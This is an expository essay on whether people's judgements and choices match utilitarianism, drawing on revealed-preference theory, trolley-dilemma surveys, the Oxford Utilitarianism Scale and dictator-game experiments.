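# Whether people are utilitarians: the gap between ethical theories and revealed human preferences

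## What would it take for a person to be a utilitarian?

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. Jeremy Bentham set it out in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote its other classic statements in the nineteenth century. The theory is a claim about what people ought to do, so it could be true even if nobody had ever acted on it. Whether people do judge and choose this way is an empirical question. Psychologists study it with questionnaires and invented dilemmas, and economists study it with experiments in which people divide real money.

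Whether people are utilitarians depends on what counts as a utilitarian. Utilitarianism consists of several claims, and a person can accept some without the others. Economists also use the word "utility" in a technical sense that has little to do with Bentham's theory. Someone may believe all of utilitarianism and still live much as her neighbours do.

### The parts of the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims that the classic utilitarians accepted. Most pairs are logically independent, so a person can accept one claim and deny the other without contradiction. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) uses only three. Five are enough to ask whether ordinary people are utilitarians: only consequences count, only wellbeing counts, wellbeing adds up across people, everyone counts equally, and a person must do the most good they can.

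Suppose Anna has promised to help her brother move flat on Saturday. She could instead work an extra shift and send the £150 she earns to a charity that treats sick children abroad. She believes, correctly, that the money would do the children more good than her help would do her brother, even after allowing for his annoyance and the harm to her reputation. A utilitarian who accepts those facts has to conclude that Anna should work the shift. Anna helps with the move, and she could have any of several different reasons for doing so.

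Anna may think she should keep her promise simply because she made it, in which case she denies that only consequences count. For a utilitarian, a promise matters only through its effects, such as the brother's disappointment if it is broken. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected in 1930 that, on this view, a person ought to break a promise for even a slight gain in total happiness.

She might instead agree that only outcomes matter, but hold that trust between siblings is good in itself, apart from its effect on either sibling's wellbeing. Then she is still a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their outcomes, but she rejects welfarism, the claim that wellbeing alone makes an outcome good. The psychologists Caviola and Greene note in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people also report valuing beauty, biodiversity and wisdom as ends, not just for their effects on wellbeing.

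Anna might also object to adding up small benefits across people. If the charity would spread the £150 over three hundred children, each of whom gained very slightly, she might doubt that any number of slight gains amounts to more than one large one. According to the textbook chapter *Types of Utilitarianism*, a utilitarian holds that preventing some number of mild headaches, perhaps an enormous number, would be worth more than saving a life. Many readers will recoil from this. But the chapter also points out that most people would oppose extremely low speed limits, which would save lives but inconvenience a great many drivers. People may well accept this kind of addition when they think about speed limits, even if they reject it as a stated principle.

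The simplest explanation of how Anna spent her Saturday is that she gives her brother's wellbeing more weight than a stranger's. She may accept every other part of utilitarianism. A single number can express this kind of partiality. A person's weight on a stranger is how much she values one unit of a stranger's wellbeing relative to one unit of her own. A utilitarian has a weight of 1, and someone indifferent to strangers has a weight of 0. A person with a weight of 0.1 who always picks the option with the largest weighted total of wellbeing differs from a utilitarian only in that number, though it will change a great many of her choices.

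Finally, Anna may grant that working the shift would be best and admire anyone who did it, but deny that she has to. Caviola and Greene say most of us see large sacrifices for distant people this way, as praiseworthy but optional. Some utilitarians have moved toward her view. *Types of Utilitarianism* describes Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at an even greater one. On the traditional maximising version, saving 999 and saving nobody are both wrong, which seems to miss the important difference between them. Scalar utilitarians drop the sharp line between right and wrong and hold only that the more good an act would do, the more reason Sophie has to do it. If they are right, whether a person chooses as a utilitarian is a matter of degree.

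Anna carries the same boxes in all these cases. Nobody could tell from watching her which part of the theory she rejects.

### Two meanings of "utility"

Wellbeing, which philosophers often call "utility", is how well a life goes for the person living it. Utilitarians disagree about what it consists of. Bentham thought it was pleasure and the absence of pain, while others think it is getting what you want, or having a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge.

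Economists also use "utility" in another sense, for a function that assigns numbers to options so that one option gets a higher number than another if and only if the person prefers it. A person's preferences therefore maximise her utility by definition, but this doesn't show whether the things she prefers are good for her or for anyone else. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher Broome complains that the double meaning has done damage in both economics and philosophy, and he advises philosophers to stop using "utility" to mean a person's good.

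A worked case shows how little a utility function implies about morals. Three people each divide £100 with a stranger who is otherwise in the same position. Suppose that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of money, so that each extra pound does less good than the one before. Let *x* be the amount kept and *a* the weight on the stranger. Each person picks the *x* that makes

log *x* + *a* · log(100 − *x*)

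as large as possible. At the best point the last pound kept is worth exactly as much as the last pound given, so 1/*x* = *a*/(100 − *x*), and therefore *x* = 100/(1 + *a*). With *a* = 1 the person keeps £50, with *a* = 0.25 she keeps £80, and with *a* = 0 she keeps the lot. All three have perfectly good utility functions, the egoist included. Only the person with a weight of 1 is choosing as a utilitarian.

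The two meanings of "utility" are even easier to confuse in the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can construct a utility function for her such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the ratios between differences in utility are not. Because the scale looks like a real measurement of something, one may mistake the sum of these utilities across people for Bentham's total.

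Broome explains why this does not follow. Suppose a person can choose between one unit of wellbeing for sure and a fair coin toss for two units or none. The expected wellbeing is 1 either way. Plausibly the safe option is better, and someone who prefers it has a curved utility function. If her utility is the square root of her wellbeing, for example, the safe option has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. Her utility therefore reflects both how well off she would be and how she feels about risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that using such figures to decide who should get what would make the answer depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

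John Harsanyi, an economist and a utilitarian, took the other side. He argued that the same figures express how much people's various needs matter to them, and so have a proper place in ethics. Broome thinks that this argument rests on a muddle about the word, though he grants that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better one. (Harsanyi also marked off what he called ethical preferences, those a person would have if judging impartially, from the preferences that guide daily life.)

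Even if each person's utility did measure their wellbeing, an observer would still have to compare wellbeing between people. Suppose Jones wants something done and Smith wants it left undone. Their choices reveal how each man ranks the options but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, not whose preference is stronger. A utilitarian needs that comparison and has to get it from something other than choices.

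### Reading preferences off choices

Economists still learn a lot from choices alone. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chose when other options were available. If someone could have afforded B but took A, she has revealed that she likes A at least as much. One such inference is not very informative, but several can contradict each other, in which case no single utility function, selfish or generous, could have produced her choices.

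Suppose a person divides money with a stranger twice. In the first round she has £60, and every pound she gives up becomes £2 for the stranger. In the second she has £120, but every pound she gives up becomes only 50p.

One person, whom we call the sharer, keeps £30 in round one, and the stranger gets £60. In round two, he keeps £60 and the stranger gets £30. He could not have had the second outcome in round one, because getting £30 to the stranger would have cost him £15 and left him only £45. He also could not have had the first outcome in round two, because getting £60 to the stranger would have used up all his money. Since he never turned down one of these outcomes for the other, his choices are consistent.

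The waverer keeps £50 in round one, and the stranger gets £20. In round two she keeps £20, and the stranger gets £50. She gives little when giving is cheap and a great deal when it is dear. In round one she could have had the sharer's £30 and £60, which is better for both people than £20 and £50. In round two she could have had £60 and £30, which is better for both than £50 and £20. Write each outcome as (kept, stranger gets), and assume that more money for either person, other things equal, is an improvement in her eyes. Her choices then imply that

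(50, 20) is at least as good as (30, 60), which is better than (20, 50), which is at least as good as (60, 30), which is better than (50, 20).

The chain ends where it began, with an outcome that beats itself. No assignment of numbers can satisfy it.

The general check compares costs. A pound for the stranger costs 50p in round one and £2 in round two. At round-one prices, the waverer's chosen outcome costs £60 and the rejected one £45. At round-two prices, the chosen one costs £120 and the rejected one £90. Each time, she rejected a cheaper outcome that she chose in the other round. An inconsistent pair of choices like this violates what EconPort's economics teaching page, *Revealed Preferences (WARP, SARP, and GARP)*, calls the weak axiom of revealed preference. With more rounds, the contradiction may involve a longer loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The generalized axiom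 of revealed preference, or GARP, excludes loops of any length in which at least one preference is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices can come from someone "maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function", as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) puts it, if and only if it contains no such loop.

Two more characters, an egoist and a pound-counter, show what the consistency test does not settle. The pound-counter is a utilitarian who believes that a pound does the same good whoever has it, and who therefore allocates money to make the total as large as possible.

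| | Round one: keeps / stranger gets | Round two: keeps / stranger gets | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharer | £30 / £60 | £60 / £30 | Yes |
| Waverer | £50 / £20 | £20 / £50 | No |
| Egoist | £60 / £0 | £120 / £0 | Yes |
| Pound-counter | £0 / £120 | £120 / £0 | Yes |

The egoist passes as easily as anyone. In round two he does the same thing as the pound-counter, even though he does not care about the stranger and the pound-counter cares about the stranger as much as about himself. The sharer may be a utilitarian too, since his figures are what the logarithmic formula gives with a weight of 1. He and the pound-counter could agree completely about ethics and differ only about how money affects people's wellbeing. An observer therefore cannot infer a moral outlook from these choices without making an assumption about wellbeing.

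More choice data would help narrow down a person's underlying ranking, but finite data can leave it undetermined even when the choices are fully consistent, as Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes. The consistency test can still expose people whose giving has no stable pattern for a theory to describe. For this reason, economists have applied it to generosity, as Andreoni and Miller (2002) did in *Giving According to GARP* when they asked whether concern for altruism or fairness fits a well-behaved preference ordering. A person whose choices fail the test, for whatever reason, was not maximising total wellbeing by one fixed measure, but someone who passes may have been maximising almost anything.

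### Believing, judging and choosing

Calling someone a utilitarian can mean that she accepts the theory, that her judgments about particular cases match what the theory implies, or that she makes the choices it requires. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) advises against relying on simply asking people whether they accept utilitarianism. The idea that we should promote everyone's happiness sounds attractive, but many people who agree with it change their minds when they see what it implies as the sole rule of conduct. Lay people who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract also do not tend to reject opposing principles about duties and rights. A survey that asked only whether we should promote everyone's happiness would therefore count far too many people as utilitarians. To count as accepting the theory, a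 person would have to endorse it while understanding its unattractive implications, including the claim that no other principle limits it.

Judgements about particular cases help test whether a person is a utilitarian. In the best-known medical case, a surgeon could secretly kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If the details are filled in suitably, the killing produces more wellbeing, yet most people find it abominable. A person who condemns the surgeon but says she accepts utilitarianism needs to explain how she can hold both views. Approving of the killing, however, is only weak evidence that someone is a utilitarian, since she might approve because she cares little about the victim. Kahane and colleagues therefore look for patterns across many judgements and treat being a utilitarian as a matter of degree. They think few if any people outside philosophy are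 fully utilitarian.

Choices with something at stake, above all money, time and bodily risk, are the evidence of how a person acts, but they cannot settle what she believes. Someone who keeps smoking may sincerely think that she ought to stop. Kahane and colleagues note that even avowed utilitarians admit to falling short of full impartiality, and it would be odd to conclude that none of them believes the theory.

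Utilitarianism itself also gives a reason why a believer might not look like a utilitarian. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should work out the total consequences before each act. They offered the theory as a criterion of right, a statement of what makes acts right, and not as a procedure for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return makes an investment good, but the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop picking shares.

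R. M. Hare developed this into what philosophers now call two-level utilitarianism, in an essay that Sen and Williams reprint. He imagines an archangel with complete information and no selfish bias, who can work out the best act in every case. If the archangel were bringing up ordinary children, he would implant firm general principles, such as keeping promises and standing by friends, and would want the children to feel real repugnance at breaking them. He would not teach them to calculate, because they would lack the time and the facts and would skew their calculations in their own favour. He would choose the principles for their results in situations that people actually meet, and ignore fantastic ones. Hare reserves calculation for resolving conflicts between principles, dealing with highly unusual cases and, most importantly in his view, selecting the principles that people teach.

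Hare accepts that letting down one's closest friend will occasionally be the best act, and that a well-brought-up person will be unable to do it. She acts wrongly, though from the best of motives. The archangel would still want her raised this way, because making her less loyal would do more harm in more common cases. On this account, Anna might be a utilitarian even though she carries boxes for her brother.

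A problem with this defence is that if all ordinary conduct is compatible with believing the theory, conduct is no longer evidence of whether someone believes it. Sen and Williams raise a related worry by asking where the utilitarian justification resides when people live by non-utilitarian rules. If Anna has never thought of her loyalty as a means to anything, her society may have a utilitarian justification for teaching it, but that does not make her a utilitarian. A two-level utilitarian should differ from her neighbours in being willing to revise a rule on learning that another would do more good, and in turning to total wellbeing when her rules conflict.

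Hare's argument is also a better defence of some choices than of others. He recommends fixed principles mainly for moments of stress, poor information and temptation, and reserves calculation for "a cool hour". Deciding at a desk how much to give away this year, with the charities' results to hand, is much closer to a cool hour than to an emergency, although the temptation to favour oneself remains. A believer in utilitarianism who gives very little can reply that a modest rule she will keep does more good than a severe one she would abandon. That may be true of her, but it would also be a convenient belief for someone who gave little weight to strangers' welfare.

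## Do people's moral judgements follow utilitarianism?

People's moral judgements agree with utilitarianism on some questions and depart from it on others, and someone who agrees with it on one question is often no more likely to agree with it on another. Psychologists were slow to notice this because, for more than a decade, most of those who studied "utilitarian" judgement asked only about cases in which somebody can kill one person to save several.

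### One life for five

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. In the loop case, which falls in between, the bystander can divert the trolley, but the side track leads back to the five, who survive only because the trolley hits a worker whose body stops it. A utilitarian who takes the stories at face value would intervene in all three cases, because one person dies instead of five.

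Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put the three cases to visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. They report answers from 70,000 participants in ten languages. Each participant saw the cases in random order and chose what a man in the scene should do. Averaged across countries, 81% said he should sacrifice the one person in switch, 72% in loop and 51% in footbridge. Support for the sacrifice ranked the three cases in the same order in every country.

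The same people answered all three questions, so in the average country at least 30% of them would sacrifice one person in switch but not in footbridge. Those people are not simply minimising deaths. Many of the others who would pull the switch may not be utilitarians either. A long tradition in ethics holds that one may sometimes cause a death as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Someone who believes this will divert the trolley but refuse to push. Kahane and colleagues point out that philosophers introduced the trolley cases to explore questions within deontology, the family of theories built on duties and rights, not to separate deontologists from utilitarians.

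The 51% figure for pushing needs some caution. The participants were volunteers in a viral online experiment, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. *What we say and what we do* describes an "almost universal refusal" to push, and Caviola and Greene cite a study in which 31% approved. Approval also seems to have risen over the decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The ranking of the cases is much better established than the level of approval in any one of them.

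The footbridge case differs from the switch case in two ways. The man's death is the means of saving the five, and the bystander has to use physical force on him. Experimenters can change one of these at a time. In the trapdoor case, the bystander drops the man onto the track by hitting a switch, so his death is still the means of saving the five, but nobody pushes him.

| Case | Does the victim's body stop the trolley? | Does the bystander push him? | Approval in Awad and colleagues | Approval in the study cited by Caviola and Greene |
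|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% | |
| Loop | Yes | No | 72% | |
| Trapdoor | Yes | No | | 59% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% | 31% |

Pushing lowers approval by 28 points even though it doesn't change who lives and who dies. Using the victim's body seems to matter less, since approval is only 9 points lower in the loop case than in the switch case. But many people find it hard to say whether the bystander in the loop case intends the worker's death or merely foresees it, so this comparison may understate the effect.

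Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the original American experiments on force and intention in 45 countries. Pushing the victim, which psychologists call personal force, affected judgements in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In Western countries, its effect also depended on whether the bystander meant to use the victim. Elsewhere, the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive and varied with which participants the researchers excluded. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, tested 46 dilemmas and found that judgements also depend on who benefits and whether the death was avoidable. A utilitarian would care about avoidability too, because killing someone who is about to die anyway does much less harm.

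Countries differ widely in how many people accept the sacrifice. Awad and colleagues found more acceptance where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of .67 for switch and .64 for footbridge on a scale from −1 to 1. They suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and that a bad impression does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This is a conjecture, since researchers had shown the effect on trust only in Western countries. If it is right, some answers to trolley questions reflect what people can safely say, or even think, among their neighbours.

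Evidence from small-scale societies is limited and mixed. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, while *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which people from a remote valley in Papua were less inclined to accept it than Canadians were. Awad and colleagues interpret the shared ranking of the three cases as a sign of basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this interpretation.

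Another problem is that in every trolley case, the person who follows the rule against killing does nothing, so refusing to push may express a principle or just a reluctance to act. People judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. Caviola and Greene describe one tennis player who recommends poisonous food to his opponent and another who merely lets his opponent eat it. People think the first player is worse, though both knowingly chose the same outcome. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* criticises the trolley cases for pairing rule-following with inaction and for being unrealistic "to the point of being ludicrous", and offers dilemmas based on historic events instead.

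The setting of a dilemma can change how people judge it. When Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved the structure of a trolley problem into a more familiar setting, the effect of the agent's role on people's judgements reversed. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* used realistic choices, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders, and found that people's reliance on rules shifts with how earlier decisions turned out. Hare would have approved of that, since he wanted people to choose their rules by results. But someone who drops a rule after a bad outcome may not be thinking about total wellbeing.

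### Emotion, reasoning and the psychopath's answer

The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the trolley results as a competition between two mental processes. One is fast and emotional. Over a lifetime, people come to feel bad about acts such as shoving someone, because those acts usually end badly, and the feeling then arises regardless of what the act would achieve in a particular case. The other process is slow and deliberate, and compares the consequences of each option. Diverting a trolley provokes little emotion, so people usually decide by counting lives, but pushing a man provokes a strong aversion, and most people in Greene's studies followed that feeling.

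Caviola and Greene review the evidence, though Greene is defending his own theory. Much of the best evidence comes from patients. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, leaves general reasoning intact but stops people from bringing emotional responses into their decisions. Several studies found that patients with this damage give the utilitarian answer even in cases like footbridge. So do people with alexithymia, a disorder that detaches them from their emotions. Patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala give fewer utilitarian answers and describe their decisions as more emotional.

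Healthy people fit the pattern to some extent. They give more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a second language, apparently because using that language dampens their emotions. People who do well on trick questions also give more utilitarian answers. In one such question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though it is tempting to answer 10.

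This is good evidence that emotion holds people back from pushing. But people may approve of the push, or of a surgeon killing one patient to save five, only because they lack concern for the victim.

Findings on psychopathy make this worry hard to dismiss. Many studies have found that people with more psychopathic traits are more willing to approve of the sacrifice, both in clinical groups and in the general population. People who endorse forms of egoism are also more willing to approve of it. Respondents favour the sacrifice more when they stand to gain personally, and they are more inclined to save compatriots than foreigners. Utilitarianism does not support egoism or this favouring of oneself and one's compatriots.

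Part of the psychopathy finding fits Greene's theory, which predicts that people with blunted emotions will approve of pushing. But many researchers also called this answer a "utilitarian judgement" and treated a person's score on such cases as a measure of how utilitarian they are, and the finding counts against that.

Process dissociation estimates a person's aversion to causing harm separately from their concern to save the larger number. Kahane and colleagues, drawing on this work, say that the link with antisocial traits probably comes from a weaker aversion to harm. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* raises a similar question about the push, which could lower approval by strengthening the aversion to harm, weakening the concern for the five, or both.

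Even a real concern for the five is much less than utilitarianism demands. It requires no sacrifice from the respondent, and all the people on the tracks are strangers standing close together. In earlier work, Kahane and colleagues compared answers to sacrificial dilemmas with signs of impartial concern, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries. They consistently found no relation or a negative one, even after controlling for antisocial traits.

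Approval of the sacrifice is also less consistently linked to reasoning than Greene's theory suggests. Among 282 online workers, those who most enjoyed effortful thinking were no more likely to approve of it. Kahane and colleagues add that enjoying thought is not the same as engaging in it, so this result does not refute Greene. It is a separate question whether an emotional origin would discredit the refusal to push.

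### Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm

Kahane and colleagues think earlier researchers had measured only one of the ways utilitarianism departs from common morality. A utilitarian will harm some people to produce a greater total good, which they call instrumental harm. She also cares about everyone's wellbeing equally, even when this requires great personal sacrifice, which they call impartial beneficence. The trolley cases test people's views on instrumental harm but largely leave out impartial beneficence.

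To measure both, they built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They began with more than 200 items from earlier studies, most of them variations on switching and pushing, and searched the philosophical literature for other points where utilitarianism conflicts with common morality. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, then judged how well each of 94 statements separated utilitarians from everyone else. The team revised the list to 77 statements and asked 960 online workers how far they agreed with each, from 1 to 7.

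Factor analysis, which finds statements that people tend to accept or reject together, produced four groups. The team discarded two. One covered traditional rules about matters such as sex and punishment, which many non-utilitarians also reject. The other covered lies and promises, and few people think that lying or breaking a promise is always wrong. The team then removed more statements, leaving nine.

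Five of the statements measure impartial beneficence. One is that people should care equally about everybody and should not favour those close to them. Another is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could do others a great deal of good. The other three are that people should sacrifice a leg to save a life, that they should donate a kidney, and that failing to help is as bad as doing harm. Two of the four statements on instrumental harm are that it is permissible to torture an innocent person if this is necessary to find a bomb that would kill hundreds, and that a short period of political oppression is acceptable if nothing else will secure people's happiness.

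The scale has exactly two dimensions partly because of the team's view of what is distinctive about utilitarianism. But their data are also strong evidence against a single dimension. When they tried to explain answers to fifteen of the statements by one underlying tendency, the model scored .287 on an index of fit, and they had wanted at least .95.

The correlation between impartial beneficence and instrumental harm was .04 among the 960 people and .14 in a second sample of 282. When Kahane and colleagues divided the second sample into high and low scorers on each dimension, 50 people scored high on both, compared with about 40 expected if the two were unrelated. Knowing that someone would give away her spare money therefore gives almost no help in predicting whether she would torture an innocent man to stop a bomb.

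The two dimensions also go with different traits and attitudes. These are the correlations from the second sample, with an asterisk where the result was not statistically significant:

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .16 |
| Approval of killing one to save more | .21 | .32 |
| Support for the impartial or self-sacrificing choice in other dilemmas | .50 | .07* |
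| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus given to charity | .40 | .03* |
| Empathic concern | .33 | −.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | .09* | .30 |
| Religiosity | .15 | −.06* |

This largely resolves the puzzle about psychopathy, because psychopathic traits go with a willingness to harm but show no clear link with impartial concern. People who endorsed instrumental harm also offered no more of the imaginary bonus than others did, even though generosity cost them nothing. Believers' slightly higher scores on impartial beneficence make sense given the parable of the Good Samaritan, although religious leaders have often denounced utilitarianism.

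People high in impartial beneficence were somewhat more willing to approve of killing one person to save more, whereas the earlier work had found no such link. Kahane and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the wording, since this time they asked what a third person should do instead of what the respondent should do, but they leave the question open.

The average overall score was about 3.5, where 4 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and only 4% or 5% of people averaged 5 or more.

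Moral philosophers answered quite differently. In a sample of 81, more than half of them graduate students, the two dimensions correlated at .75. We would expect this of people who reason from a theory. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally and nothing else counts, one must give away the money and, in the right circumstances, push the man. People who start from sympathy for others may also feel sympathy for the man on the bridge, and so be reluctant to push him.

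The correlation of .75 is probably too high for philosophers in general. Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, and a sample with many people at both ends tends to produce a stronger correlation. It is also unclear whether studying philosophy leads people to hold or reject both views together, or whether philosophy attracts people who already do. The correlation was about as strong among graduate students as among more senior philosophers, so if training is responsible, it seems to have its effect early.

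In *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on 378 mostly young and well-educated Germans in 2019, and on another 348 after the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. Impartial beneficence and instrumental harm correlated at .04 in the first sample and .07 in the second. Empathic concern again correlated with impartial beneficence, at about .3 in both samples, but its negative correlation with instrumental harm was not significant. The Germans also endorsed impartial beneficence more than the Americans did, averaging 4.33 in the first sample.

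The German study also exposed a weakness in the scale. The two-dimensional model fit the data slightly less well than the usual standards require until the researchers allowed for extra links between the kidney and leg statements, and between those on impartiality and spare money. Three of the five statements on impartial beneficence are about self-sacrifice, and only one directly rejects favouring those close to us, so a person who thinks morality is extremely demanding but still puts her own children first would score fairly high. Ambrasė and colleagues mention a proposal to split this part of the scale, but advise against a complete revision.

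Average agreement with impartial beneficence fell to 4.09 in the later German sample. The researchers had expected it to rise, because people had been asked to make sacrifices for the general good during the pandemic. Agreement fell significantly on only one statement, that failing to help is as bad as harming, from 4.65 to 3.83. The two samples were made up of different people, so we can't conclude from these figures that anyone changed their mind.

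Results from other translations are mixed. Turkish, French and Spanish versions support the two dimensions, but a study of fifteen languages found a different structure in some of them. In Turkey, the links with empathy were also reversed. The separation of the two dimensions is well supported among the people researchers have studied most closely, mainly educated people in rich Western countries. How each dimension relates to other traits, such as empathy, is less certain.

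### Do judgements predict acts?

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had participants choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and giving the shock to a single other mouse. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know this. A conference summary by the same team, *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, 2018), reports 208 participants.

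*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* reports that participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they would shock the single mouse, but did predict how they felt and thought about the decision. People refused to shock the one mouse more often when they only imagined the choice, and paid more attention to the outcome when the mice appeared to be real and in danger.

Colman (2019), in a comment on the experiment, objects that the researchers never asked participants what they thought was morally right in the mouse dilemma. They compared what participants did to the mice with a general leaning inferred from other dilemmas. Someone who thought it right to shock the single mouse, and did so, would have acted as she judged, whatever she had said about trolleys. Many people who would never kill one human to save five may have no comparable rule about mice.

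Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their study was large enough to detect a fairly weak link. It had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of about .15, and at least a 97% chance of finding one of about .21. That was the correlation, in a separate group, between people's answers to the dilemmas and what they said they would do to imaginary mice. The difference between mice and people therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But .21 is low, so one imaginary choice was a poor guide even to another.

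The direction of the change fits poorly with Greene's theory. The BPS's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* notes that a live animal should stir more emotion than a paragraph of text, and so should produce more refusals. Greene might answer that giving a shock involves no push and so provokes little emotion. The experimenters speculate that people answering hypothetical questions want to seem like someone who would never deliberately harm anyone. This would fit the evidence that others distrust people who endorse the sacrifice, but the same article says one could just as easily argue the opposite.

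There is even less evidence on whether the Oxford scale predicts conduct. Ambrasė and colleagues followed 39 people and compared their scores with their own reports of how they had behaved under quarantine rules. The relation with instrumental harm was shaped like an upside-down U. With so few people and no independent check on their reports, this result at most justifies a larger study.

### What makes an outcome good?

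Researchers who use trolley cases assume that everyone agrees which outcome is better, and ask only what one may do to bring it about. Caviola and Greene also summarise the much smaller body of research on whether people rank outcomes by total wellbeing.

The best-known test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that would give people a maximally happy experience for life, none of it real, and asked whether they would plug in. Most people say no, as he expected, so they seem to reject the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. But when researchers asked people to suppose that they were already living in such a machine, and that life outside would be different or worse, most wanted to stay. People's attachment to the life they already have may partly explain both answers. Refusing the machine is evidence only against utilitarians who, like Bentham,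 equate wellbeing with pleasure. Utilitarians who equate it with getting what one wants can refuse to plug in if they want a real life.

Questions about distribution test utilitarianism more directly. Other things equal, people prefer a world with more wellbeing. But they often choose a more equal distribution over one with a higher total, and some would give priority to the worst off even when others could gain more. Some also want an immoral person to suffer even when it benefits nobody.

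A utilitarian can favour equal incomes, because extra money benefits the poor more, but not equal wellbeing for its own sake. Respondents may not distinguish between the two. Someone told that one group has a wellbeing of 80 and another 40 may treat the numbers much like salaries. If so, these studies overestimate how far people depart from utilitarianism.

People's judgements become less stable when the size of the population can change. Most think it is good to add a happy person to the world, and prefer more happy people to fewer when all are equally happy. Both judgements agree with a utilitarianism that counts total wellbeing. But people may also prefer a world of 1,000 maximally happy people to one of 100,000 people who are half as happy. If maximal happiness is 100 units of wellbeing per person, the first world contains 100,000 units and the second 5 million. People who prefer the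 first world seem to be judging by average wellbeing and accepting a total that is 98% lower.

People who focus on average wellbeing can make stranger judgements when everyone is suffering. Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of −80, and ten more could be added at −60. The average would improve from −80 to −70, but the total would fall from −800 to −1,400. Caviola and Greene report that people can prefer to add the extra people in cases like this, although doing so helps nobody and creates ten more miserable lives.

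When people reflect more carefully, they rely less on a population's average happiness, which moves them closer to total utilitarianism. But their judgements about populations depend on how researchers frame the question and often conflict with one another, so no consistent theory could agree with all of them.

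## How much of their own money will people give up for a stranger?

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money and lets her pass as much of it as she likes to another person, who has no say. They play only once and never learn each other's identity, so the dictator cannot earn a reward or a better reputation by giving. Someone who wanted only money would therefore keep it all.

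Many dictators give some of the money away. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred of these experiments, published over 25 years. Gifts cluster at nothing and half, according to *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022), a review of the field. The average gift is usually between a fifth and a third of the money. It was 30.8% among more than 3,500 dictators who had first shown that they knew which choice would pay them most, so confusion about the rules does not explain the giving.

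These gifts are hard to explain with the simplest account of generosity. Suppose a dictator maximises *s* + *w* · *o*, where *s* is what she keeps, *o* is what the other person gets and *w* is her weight on a stranger's money. If giving a pound costs her a pound, she keeps everything when *w* is below 1 and gives everything when it is above 1. She has a reason to give only part of the money only if her willingness to give falls as she gives. It might fall because an extra pound means less to whoever has more, or because she cares about the gap between them. To learn more, an experimenter has to vary the cost of giving.

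### Changing the price of giving

Andreoni and Miller had 176 students from economics courses divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, who was another student. Each student made eight decisions in most sessions and eleven in the last, with 40 to 100 tokens to divide each time. A token was worth one to four points, often more to one person than to the other, and each point paid ten cents. In one decision, a student had 40 tokens worth three points each if she kept them and one point each if she gave them away, so giving the stranger a dollar cost her three. At the end, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid it out.

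The students gave more when giving cost less, but the change was modest. On average, they passed 21% of their tokens when a dollar for the stranger cost them $2, 23% when it cost $1 and 31% when it cost 50 cents. In the one session with more extreme prices, they passed 9% at $4 and 37% at 25 cents. Someone who wanted only to make the total payout as large as possible would pass nothing when the price was above $1 and everything when it was below.

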